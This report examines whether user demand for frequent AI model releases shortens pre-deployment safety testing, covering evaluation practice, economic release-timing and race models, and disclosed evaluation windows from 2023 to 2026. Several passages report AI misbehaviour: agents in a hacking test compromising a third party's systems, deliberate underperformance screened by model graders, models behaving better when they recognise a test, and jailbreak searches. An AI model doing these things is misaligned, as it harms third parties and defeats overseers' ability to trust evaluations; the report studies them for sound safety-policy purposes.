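# User Demand for Frequent AI Releases and the Time Left for Safety Testing

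## What happens between training a model and releasing it

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards before the public can use it. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their makers, chiefly companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, look for abilities that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its users or working around the controls on it. They allow anywhere from days to months for this testing.

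One explanation for the shorter periods is that users now expect a new model every few weeks, and companies trim their testing to keep up. To judge this explanation, we need to know what the testing involves, because more money and computers can speed up some parts but do little for others.

### From checkpoint to system card

During training, a company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and one of these becomes the release candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the testing around that choice in some detail. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training, then bases its risk assessment on the release candidate and the trend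 across earlier snapshots. It also tests a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because when a model refuses a question about a virus, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly.

Automated tests make up most of the work by volume. Software sets the model a task and scores the result. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known security flaw and has to build a working attack. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 five attempts at each of the 41 flaws under each of two set-ups, and the model produced a complete attack in 222 of the 410 runs.

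People then test the model. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from it and rate what they obtain. Anthropic's biologists and chemists scored each scenario from 0, no more useful than a textbook, to 4, the insight of a world-leading expert. The company also ran a tabletop exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent specialists graded the plans. Participants in these studies generally used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic considers representative. Using a snapshot lets slow studies start before training ends, but it differs slightly from the model the company releases.

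Outside organisations test the model too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, though it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours trying to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. Unlike METR's ten days, the 74 hours measure labour rather than calendar time, so one person could spread them over two weeks or several people could finish them in two days.

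Someone must then interpret the scores, and the interpretation can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of practical biology on which experts set a bar of 80%. Astra scored 63% on its answers as given, and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it exploited a different flaw that it had recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built new tests from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Models now do some of the reviewing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of having one Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts from another for signs of deliberate underperformance. A researcher then checked the flagged transcripts by hand.

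When tests expose a weakness, the company can retrain the model, restrict who may use it, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. It then has to test again, because the fix may fail or bring back an old weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this process for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Staff reran earlier jailbreaks to check that they still failed, then began a new round of attacks on the strengthened system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it improved and tested these protections.

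OpenAI also now requires a model of Astra's class to pass alignment tests, which check whether it keeps to its instructions and limits, before staff may use it. Staff use is restricted at first. OpenAI introduced these rules after AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems.

The decision to release a model usually includes a choice of safeguards. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic describes it as a decision, made after the evaluations, to release the model with a particular set of safeguards. A company that is unsure of its results can therefore tighten the safeguards instead of testing for longer. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, described something close to this in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company had run internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and outside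 attacks on Claude Fable 5, but it still chose to be "deliberately more conservative" at launch and sent some legitimate scientific questions to a weaker model.

The company publishes the system card with the model and may keep editing it afterward. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in the month after launch, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfiguration had made inaccurate. Such corrections are weak evidence of haste, since a technical report of this length would contain errors on any schedule.

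### What can be hurried

More computers speed up automated tests by running thousands of attempts at once, but a test still can't finish before its longest attempt does. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with no expert guidance and up to 64 parallel helper agents. The first success took 29 hours. Experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and repeating the test took another 12 hours. More computers would not obviously shorten an attempt like this, and the minimum testing time grows as models become able to work for longer.

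Red-teaming and transcript review go faster with more staff, if a company can find them. Few people, for example, are qualified to judge whether a plan for making a pathogen would work.

Other evidence takes time to gather. For a study with human participants, researchers have to recruit people, give them time to work and have the results graded. Laboratory studies take even longer. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology partly because of its results on written tests, and said that further "wet-lab uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people doing real laboratory work, might change that conclusion. It released Astra without waiting for those studies, but took the cautious option of applying the safeguards that go with the higher rating.

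It also takes time to learn how a model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic says its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment is somewhat weaker than its evidence on the previous model, because its staff had used the new one less. Computing power can replace some of this experience. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work and counted how often monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. However, a simulation of past work only includes the kinds of task that staff have already set.

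Developers can't test a repair until they have made it, and they can't know at the start how many rounds of repair a model will need. If the launch date is fixed in advance, time is most likely to run out during the last rounds of repair and retesting.

### Why frequent releases need not mean short tests

Two measures of time are easy to confuse. The *evaluation window* is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date the findings are due or the model is released. The *release interval* is the number of days between consecutive model releases, from one company or several. Anyone can calculate the release interval from launch announcements, but the evaluation window is known only where a company or an evaluator discloses it, so people may be tempted to infer it from the release interval.

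Testing can last longer than the gap between releases when work on successive models overlaps. Twelve days separate Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. METR, an outside tester, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. A period that long would not fit into the twelve-day gap, but testers can start on the second model before the first is released. Training overlaps too. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, six days before Astra launched.

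If every model spends *W* days in testing and a company launches one every *I* days, then on average *W*/*I* models are in testing at any moment. With a six-week window and a launch every three weeks, that makes two. If the company launches twice as often, the number rises to four. Each model still gets its six weeks, but unless the company doubles its testers and computers, each receives half the attention. More frequent launches can therefore reduce how thoroughly each model is tested without shortening the window, and counting days would not reveal this.

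Companies also save effort by testing some models less. Anthropic says that it may skip laborious studies, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, for models that do not advance the frontier. It says Opus 4.8 was such a model. The company also publishes a periodic risk report covering all its models, so each new system card mainly has to explain what has changed. This is reasonable if the new model resembles its predecessors, which testing has to establish.

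A long interval is no guarantee either. A company that releases twice a year can train until the last fortnight and test in what remains. Outside evaluators have had reason to notice this: according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests were until recently often done on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. (Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, and would itself benefit from earlier access.)

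### The claim, and what else could explain the hurry

The claim that user demand shortens safety testing rests on three assumptions: users expect frequent releases, companies set launch dates to meet that expectation, and those dates reduce the time for testing. Any one of these can be false on its own. Users might want a better model but care little how often one appears. Launch dates might depend on when training runs finish. A company might also set a date under pressure, then move it when the tests go badly, as OpenAI did with parts of its Astra schedule.

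Release deadlines could plausibly reduce the time left for safety testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that short access windows for external evaluators help developers meet release deadlines, while longer ones may delay a release. This gives developers a motive to keep the windows short. The paper classifies kinds of access and does not measure how often developers put deadlines ahead of longer testing, or explain where the deadlines come from.

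Pressure to release a model quickly could come from several sources besides users, most obviously rival companies. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. This first release was on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The timing looks like a race, but the dates alone cannot show whether either company moved because of the other.

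Investors may also push companies to release models quickly. They pay for training runs long before customers do, and may want visible progress before they fund the next one. This pressure would exist even if users were willing to wait.

AI-assisted research can increase the supply of new models, because developers finish models sooner when earlier models help build them. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 meaningfully sped up its research in many circumstances, though it had not yet seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its research pace. AI can also speed up automated testing, but it does much less to speed up studies that depend on people.

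Government access rules may lengthen the time for testing or delay a launch, regardless of what users want. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues report. If testing windows grew after such a rule took effect, that would not show that users had become more patient.

If users were content with half as many releases, and all else stayed the same, testing might not last any longer. The company would have more time between launches, but it could spend that time on training instead of testing. Each release would then probably bring a larger jump in ability, and testers would have more new abilities to examine in the same number of days. Testing would improve only if some of the spare time or staff went to it.

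The phrase "all else stayed the same" is a harder problem, because user demand usually reaches a company through competition. Impatient users who have nowhere else to go can complain, but they cannot do much harm to a company that makes them wait. If a rival has a newer model, they can leave, and the company loses revenue. Much of the competitive pressure also depends on users' appetite for new models, since a rival's launch is a threat largely because users might leave for it. A study that "controls for competition" may therefore remove the effect it is meant to measure.

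AI companies compete for users, but they also compete for researchers, investors and a technical lead that could compound if AI speeds up research. None of these other pressures depends on the public wanting a new chatbot this month. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier companies called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development in September 2026. Such a public call makes most sense if each of them thinks slowing down alone would hurt their company. It doesn't show whether they fear losing users or losing the technical lead, and more patient users would relieve only the first fear.

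## What economic models of release timing predict

Software makers had to decide when to stop testing long before language models existed, and engineers and economists have built several models of that decision. These models show which quantities matter and make different predictions about when testing gets shorter, which can be checked against evidence. None of them can settle whether impatient users shorten AI testing.

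### When another day of testing stops paying

Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Goel and Okumoto with first solving the release problem for software, in 1980. Goel and Okumoto assume that a program starts with *a* flaws and that testers find each remaining flaw at the same daily rate, *b*. Discoveries come quickly at first and then slow down as the flaws run out:

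flaws found by day *t* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Each flaw costs *c*₁ to fix before release and a larger amount, *c*₂, afterward. Each day of testing costs *c*₃, which includes the testers' wages. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) note in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that it can also include the cost of delivering late. Impatient users add to this part of *c*₃, since some may cancel or go elsewhere each day they wait.

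On day *t*, testers find about *ab*e^(−*bt*) flaws, and each one they catch saves the company *c*₂ − *c*₁. Testing pays for itself while that saving is larger than *c*₃. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the best testing time, *T*:

*T* = (1/*b*) ln[*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃]

Take some purely illustrative numbers. A model has 20 flaws, testers find 5% of the remaining ones each day (*b* = 0.05), catching a flaw early saves 10 units of money, and a day's delay costs 1. The company should then test for about 46 days and release with 2 flaws left. Changing one number at a time, and then two together, gives these results:

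| Change to the example | Best testing time | Flaws left at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 days | 2 |
| Users are twice as impatient (*c*₃ = 2) | 32 days | 4 |
| The company bears half of the later harm (*c*₂ − *c*₁ = 5) | 32 days | 4 |
| Both of these | 18 days | 8 |
| Testers find flaws twice as fast (*b* = 0.1) | 30 days | 1 |

Impatience and unpaid harm have the same effect because *T* depends on the ratio of the saving from an early fix to the cost of delay. (The match is exact if early fixes cost next to nothing. If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 11, halving *c*₂ gives 30 days instead of 32.) So if a company tests for 32 days, its users may be in a hurry, or it may be ignoring harm to people who are not its customers, and we can't tell which from the length of the test. Doubling what the company pays for later harm would bring testing back to 46 days even if users' impatience had shortened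 it and they stayed just as impatient.

Faster testing also shortens the evaluation window, but it leaves fewer flaws at release. A shorter window is therefore weak evidence of worse testing unless we also know what flaws were found after release.

Users can also give developers a reason to test longer. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) counts business lost through delay as a cost of testing, and customer dissatisfaction with a faulty product as a cost of releasing. User demand therefore shortens testing only if users react more strongly to delays than to faults.

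### Where the formula breaks down for AI

The formula needs the total number of flaws, which testers have to estimate from those found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried this on a published record of 397 software faults, updating the estimate at regular intervals. Under the formula, they would first have released at 30,500 time units, but in hindsight releasing at 79,397 would have cost the least. Releasing at the earlier time would have cost about 21% more than that minimum. Waiting through 20 more updates cut the excess to about 5%. This is one dataset with assumed costs, and the calculation treats the recorded faults as the only ones, but it shows how a formula that is correct in theory can lead testers to stop too early.

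Unlike ordinary software, AI models may behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose that, for this reason, 5 of the 20 flaws in the example never show up in testing, however long the same tests run. The number of flaws found then levels off towards 15, so the formula gives 40 days of testing instead of 46, and the model is released with 7 flaws instead of 2.

The formula also treats every flaw as equally harmful. If one of the 20 would cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 10, the best testing time rises to about 125 days. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and if bankruptcy caps its loss from that flaw at 1,000 units, the best testing time for the company is only 82 days. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises the possibility that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes whose cost exceeds their ability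 to pay. In practice, nobody can reliably estimate the harm, and a rare flaw probably takes longer to find than a common one.

The smooth curve also describes some AI tests poorly. A study with human participants yields most of its evidence when it ends, so cutting the testing window from 46 days to 32 might have no effect or might prevent the study from finishing.

Goel and Okumoto count only the flaws that testers find as a benefit of delay. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) analyze a different benefit. A lab can give a new model to defenders, such as the people who secure software, before attackers can use it. The best delay balances the defenders' head start against what the lab loses by waiting, so a lab could have good reason to hold back a model even after testing has stopped finding flaws.

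### Cheap patches and large markets

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) examine how being able to patch software after selling it changes when a company releases it. They treat a patch as a fixed cost, since sending it to another million customers costs almost nothing. A company with a larger market therefore has more reason to release early with more bugs and patch them later. The 2006 version contrasts this with physical goods, where market size doesn't affect the quality a seller chooses.

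The Goel–Okumoto formula shows how a larger market could shorten testing. If twice as many customers are waiting, each day of delay may cost twice as much in lost sales, while the patch costs the same. In the example above, that shortens testing by 14 days. But the harm a flaw does also grows with the number of users. If the company has to pay for that harm, both costs in the ratio double and the testing time does not change. A large market therefore shortens testing only where the company's later costs are mostly for repairs.

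The 2003 version also adds a competitor. In that case, the firm whose product is more valuable to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would, starts with more bugs, and spends more on patches.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that a monopolist releases *later* and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, probably because a seller collects only part of the benefit that users get from having the product sooner. Early, imperfect releases can therefore be good for users, and a short test doesn't always mean something is wrong. How far this applies to AI depends on whether a patch can undo the harm. A company can correct a model that gives bad tax advice, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has copied them.

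Most AI companies run their models on their own or rented computers instead of giving customers the software. *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on software sold this way, points out that the vendor then bears more of the cost of defects. On its own, this should lengthen testing. But central control also lets the vendor deliver fixes faster, which should shorten testing, so theory alone does not determine the net effect. Browsers and online games, whose makers also patch constantly, offer some evidence of that effect.

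### Testing that users cannot see

The analysis so far has assumed that the company knows how much users care about delay and about faults. But users can't see how well the company tested a model, only when it comes out and what it does for them. Someone who uses a model for recipes and spreadsheets will never learn whether it would have helped a stranger build a weapon. Economists call a product a *credence good* if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

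Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Users of a complex AI system are in a similar position to airline passengers, who can't inspect aviation software. If users can't tell how risky a system is, they can't pay more for a safer one. They could wait to see which systems fail, but this exposes them and everyone else to the failures, some of which may be irreversible.

A company that adds two weeks of testing therefore loses two weeks of sales and may gain no customers, even if all its users would prefer a safer model. So even when users sincerely say in surveys that they want careful testing, the market may not reward it.

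Making the testing visible would only partly help, because much of the possible harm falls on people who are not users. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as the people inside. Drivers have a strong personal interest in working brakes, but chatbot users face little more risk from other people's misuse of the chatbot than non-users do.

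Business customers may be a partial exception. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The agency's own reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model. In Tsoy's analysis, competition between such firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit. The result covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, but it suggests that competition can increase care among firms that bear the losses from failures themselves.

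### Rivals who cut each other's precautions

Race models instead examine the risk that a company will skimp on safety because a competitor might get there first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams may also mind losing more than ordinary businesses do. This "enmity", *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

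If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls by half in the two-team case, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how strongly the model's outcome depends on how bad losing is for a team.

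This model does not include customers, but users who quickly switch to a rival would raise the enmity, as would researchers and investors who follow the leader.

Askell and colleagues consider a less drastic race, in which coming first is better than coming second and the race may never end. Each company would like everyone to be careful but fears being careful alone. Suppose a company gets 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 4 if neither is, 8 if it alone cuts corners and 0 if it alone is careful. It then does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine of 2 for cutting corners lowers that threshold to one-third. This is roughly how they explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't keep cutting safety to compete: regulation, liability and the market make them pay for more of their failures. They also concede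 that the race may be weaker than they assume, because companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes do better as a result.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a racing game in pairs. A "Safe" choice moved a player forward one step. An "Unsafe" choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if they won. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically weaker. The researchers designed the experiment to test the effect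 of risk levels and examined the effect of rivals afterward, so the experiment should be repeated before we rely on that finding. Still, players chose Unsafe even though the game had no impatient customers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed of an AI race comes from rivalry. In the model's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the top human experts. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. Gan divides the reasons for the hurry into the labs' preference for earlier rewards, the harm each lab's speed imposes on the others, and the contest for commercial leadership. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing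 and the common rule. Averaging the effects of removing it first and removing it second puts its share of the gap at 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

The order matters because a lab that ignores part of the harm gives more weight to every other reason for speed. In the Goel–Okumoto example, doubling users' impatience adds 2 flaws if the company pays for all later harm and 4 if it pays for half. So it makes little sense to ask exactly what percentage of hurried testing users cause.

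I would not put much weight on Gan's percentages for another reason.

Gan chooses a strength for the contest that makes the labs put half their computing power into research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two causes do not explain. Gan also leaves customer services out of the labs' payoffs, so the model could not have shown that impatient users were to blame.

Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, each holds back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress, because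 one can build a lead before the other responds.

### Which evidence would separate the explanations

If users' impatience is the main cause of short testing, tests should be short wherever delay loses many customers or sales, even at a company with no close rival. They should be longer where customers are tied to long contracts or slow to switch. In the race models, precautions depend on competition instead. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A company should therefore test longer when it is well ahead, even if its users are just as impatient.

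*Sell First, Fix Later* predicts that as the number of users grows, companies test less before launch and spend more on repairs afterward. This should apply mainly to faults that a patch can fix. If companies also cut tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, where a patch may come too late, a race to release first or harm that companies don't pay for would explain the cuts better than the low cost of patching.

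If companies test too little because users can't see the testing, they are likely to take more care over faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, than over dangerous abilities that most customers never encounter. Publishing comparable test results should lead to more careful testing, even if users are no more willing to wait.

The race models differ on whether openness between companies reduces risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that visible progress makes restraint easier, because each firm can respond if the other speeds up. They also predict that companies will slow down together once they believe a shared disaster is likely enough, whereas in the Goel–Okumoto formula each company chooses its testing time alone.

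## Evaluation windows and release intervals from 2023 to 2026

AI companies release models far more often than they did in 2023, but the evaluation windows they have disclosed have not steadily shortened. If frequent releases cut into safety testing, those windows should have become shorter as releases sped up. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, when OpenAI released a flagship model about every 100 days. It had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release in 2025, when OpenAI was releasing flagships twice as often. However, the data is limited, and some of the dates overstate how long testers had.

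### Disclosed windows

Nearly all the published figures concern external evaluators, whose access starts on a definite date. A company's own testing has no clear first day because it begins on early snapshots during training, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.6.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, gives the fullest list. It quotes a system card or evaluator's report for nearly every figure, but miclchen compiled it with an AI model and only spot-checked the results. METR's posts confirm the figures for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the latest models, some sources confirm that outside testing took place but don't give its length. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long the access lasted, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* covers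 two models from September 2026.

In the table, "UK institute" means the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. CAISI is its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model and release date | External evaluator | Time disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | miclchen |
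| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 10 weeks before launch and 6 after it | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
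| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks from access to release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days from access to release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from access to preliminary report | METR |
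| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (preview) | METR | Tested; length not given | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic's system card |
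| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | UK institute | No access before release | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK institute | Tested; length not given | ITPro |

Most of the apparent fall in testing time, from months in 2023 to days in 2025, comes from a change in what the figures describe. The entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole red-teaming programmes, in which participants joined and left at different times, and the GPT-4 entry gives only the date when OpenAI began recruiting. The later entries cover one organisation's access to one model. METR also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the list does not include how long that work took.

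Sources can disagree about how long a single evaluation lasted. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR wrote that it had "only three weeks". Both could be right if METR included time for analysis and writing. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The window is 22 days if it ends with the preliminary results and 28 if it ends with the release.

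Gemini is almost absent from the table. Google described access to Gemini 1.5 Pro only vaguely, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports, none of them on a Gemini model.

### Days of access and days of testing

Actual testing time can be shorter than the evaluation window. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and a second on 26 January. Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than those dates imply, and it gave no formal assessment.

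METR published a day-by-day record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5 for programming, which shows how a window can shrink. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received a second checkpoint.
- On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most important of METR's questions about the model and the company.
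- On 11 November, METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the warning about the bug, which left two days for the preliminary report. It published the final version on 19 November, so it may have gathered some of the evidence after the preliminary report. The earlier work was useful because METR could prepare its tests and read the early checkpoint's failed attempts. But someone who knew only that METR had "two weeks" would greatly overestimate how long it spent measuring the final model.

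A longer window doesn't fully solve this problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during 20 business days that evaluators test something quite different from the released model. A company that keeps training until shortly before launch can offer evaluators either a long time with an unfinished model or a short time with the finished one. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint.

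Some evaluators also know a company's systems before the evaluation window opens. Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Testers who have already studied a new model's safeguards can get more out of a week with it.

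The length of a testing period also doesn't show how much computing power was used. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. About 1,400 of these chips could do that in three weeks, and ten times as many could do it in about two days.

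### Time to act on the results

Testing protects the public only if the company has time to respond to the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The standard was developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under one criterion, reports should state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before the model's release. Any statement about this time meets the minimum, but full credit requires a rough figure, such as a range of dates.

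In the standard's imaginary example of a model report, the company finishes its tests on 23 December, the testing team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January, 33 days after the last test. McCaslin and colleagues regard a gap of a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management, and cite press reports, including one by the *Financial Times*, that this has happened.

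By that measure, the dated external evaluations left little time:

| Model | End of external testing or first report | Days until release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR finished on 9 September 2024 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | METR gave preliminary results on 1 August 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The UK institute finished on about 20 November 2025 | 4 |

Evaluators may have reported serious problems to the company before they finished testing, and the company's own teams had other results to work from. Still, three to six days is enough time to add a warning or tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. If a serious finding arrived that late, the company would have to postpone the launch or rely on its safeguards.

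The standard concerns only what companies report, so a company could meet this criterion by disclosing that its staff had very little time. But such disclosures would let readers compare releases, which is hard at present. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

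### The 20-day standard

The EU code's figure of at least 20 business days, published in July 2025, covers most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, gives the same figure only for "substantially novel systems" and says that evaluators often need at least that long to assess them.

The standard of twenty business days is four weeks. GPT-5's evaluation window was exactly that long, if it ended with the release. GPT-4o's red-teaming programme lasted longer, though nobody has published how long any individual tester had. Most of the other precise windows in the table are between a quarter and three-quarters of the standard. For example, METR had half the standard time for Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had less than that range, with 15% of the standard time for Opus 4.6.

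Not all of these count as breaches. Several of the evaluations took place before the code existed, and the code describes the period as appropriate for most evaluations, which leaves room for exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, the code also exempts a company from bringing in external evaluators if it has already shown that a model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under AEF-1, an upgrade such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might not count as substantially novel, since METR judged it an incremental improvement on GPT-5.

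The exemption for similar models gives companies a reason to release smaller upgrades more often. Each upgrade may be close enough to the last to justify a short test, even though a year of upgrades adds up to a large change. An evaluator would then need to compare the new model with the last one that was thoroughly tested, not just with the previous release.

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed companies for its AI Safety Index and asked for the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release:

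| Company and model | Longest external access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks |

These are maximums, so other evaluators of the same models may have had much less time. OpenAI's answer matches the three weeks between METR's first access to GPT-5 and its preliminary results. Those results came six days before the release. Google DeepMind and xAI reported the longest access but did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot check the figures with them. For Anthropic, the institute gives the date when the UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no maximum. The institute found nothing on external testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

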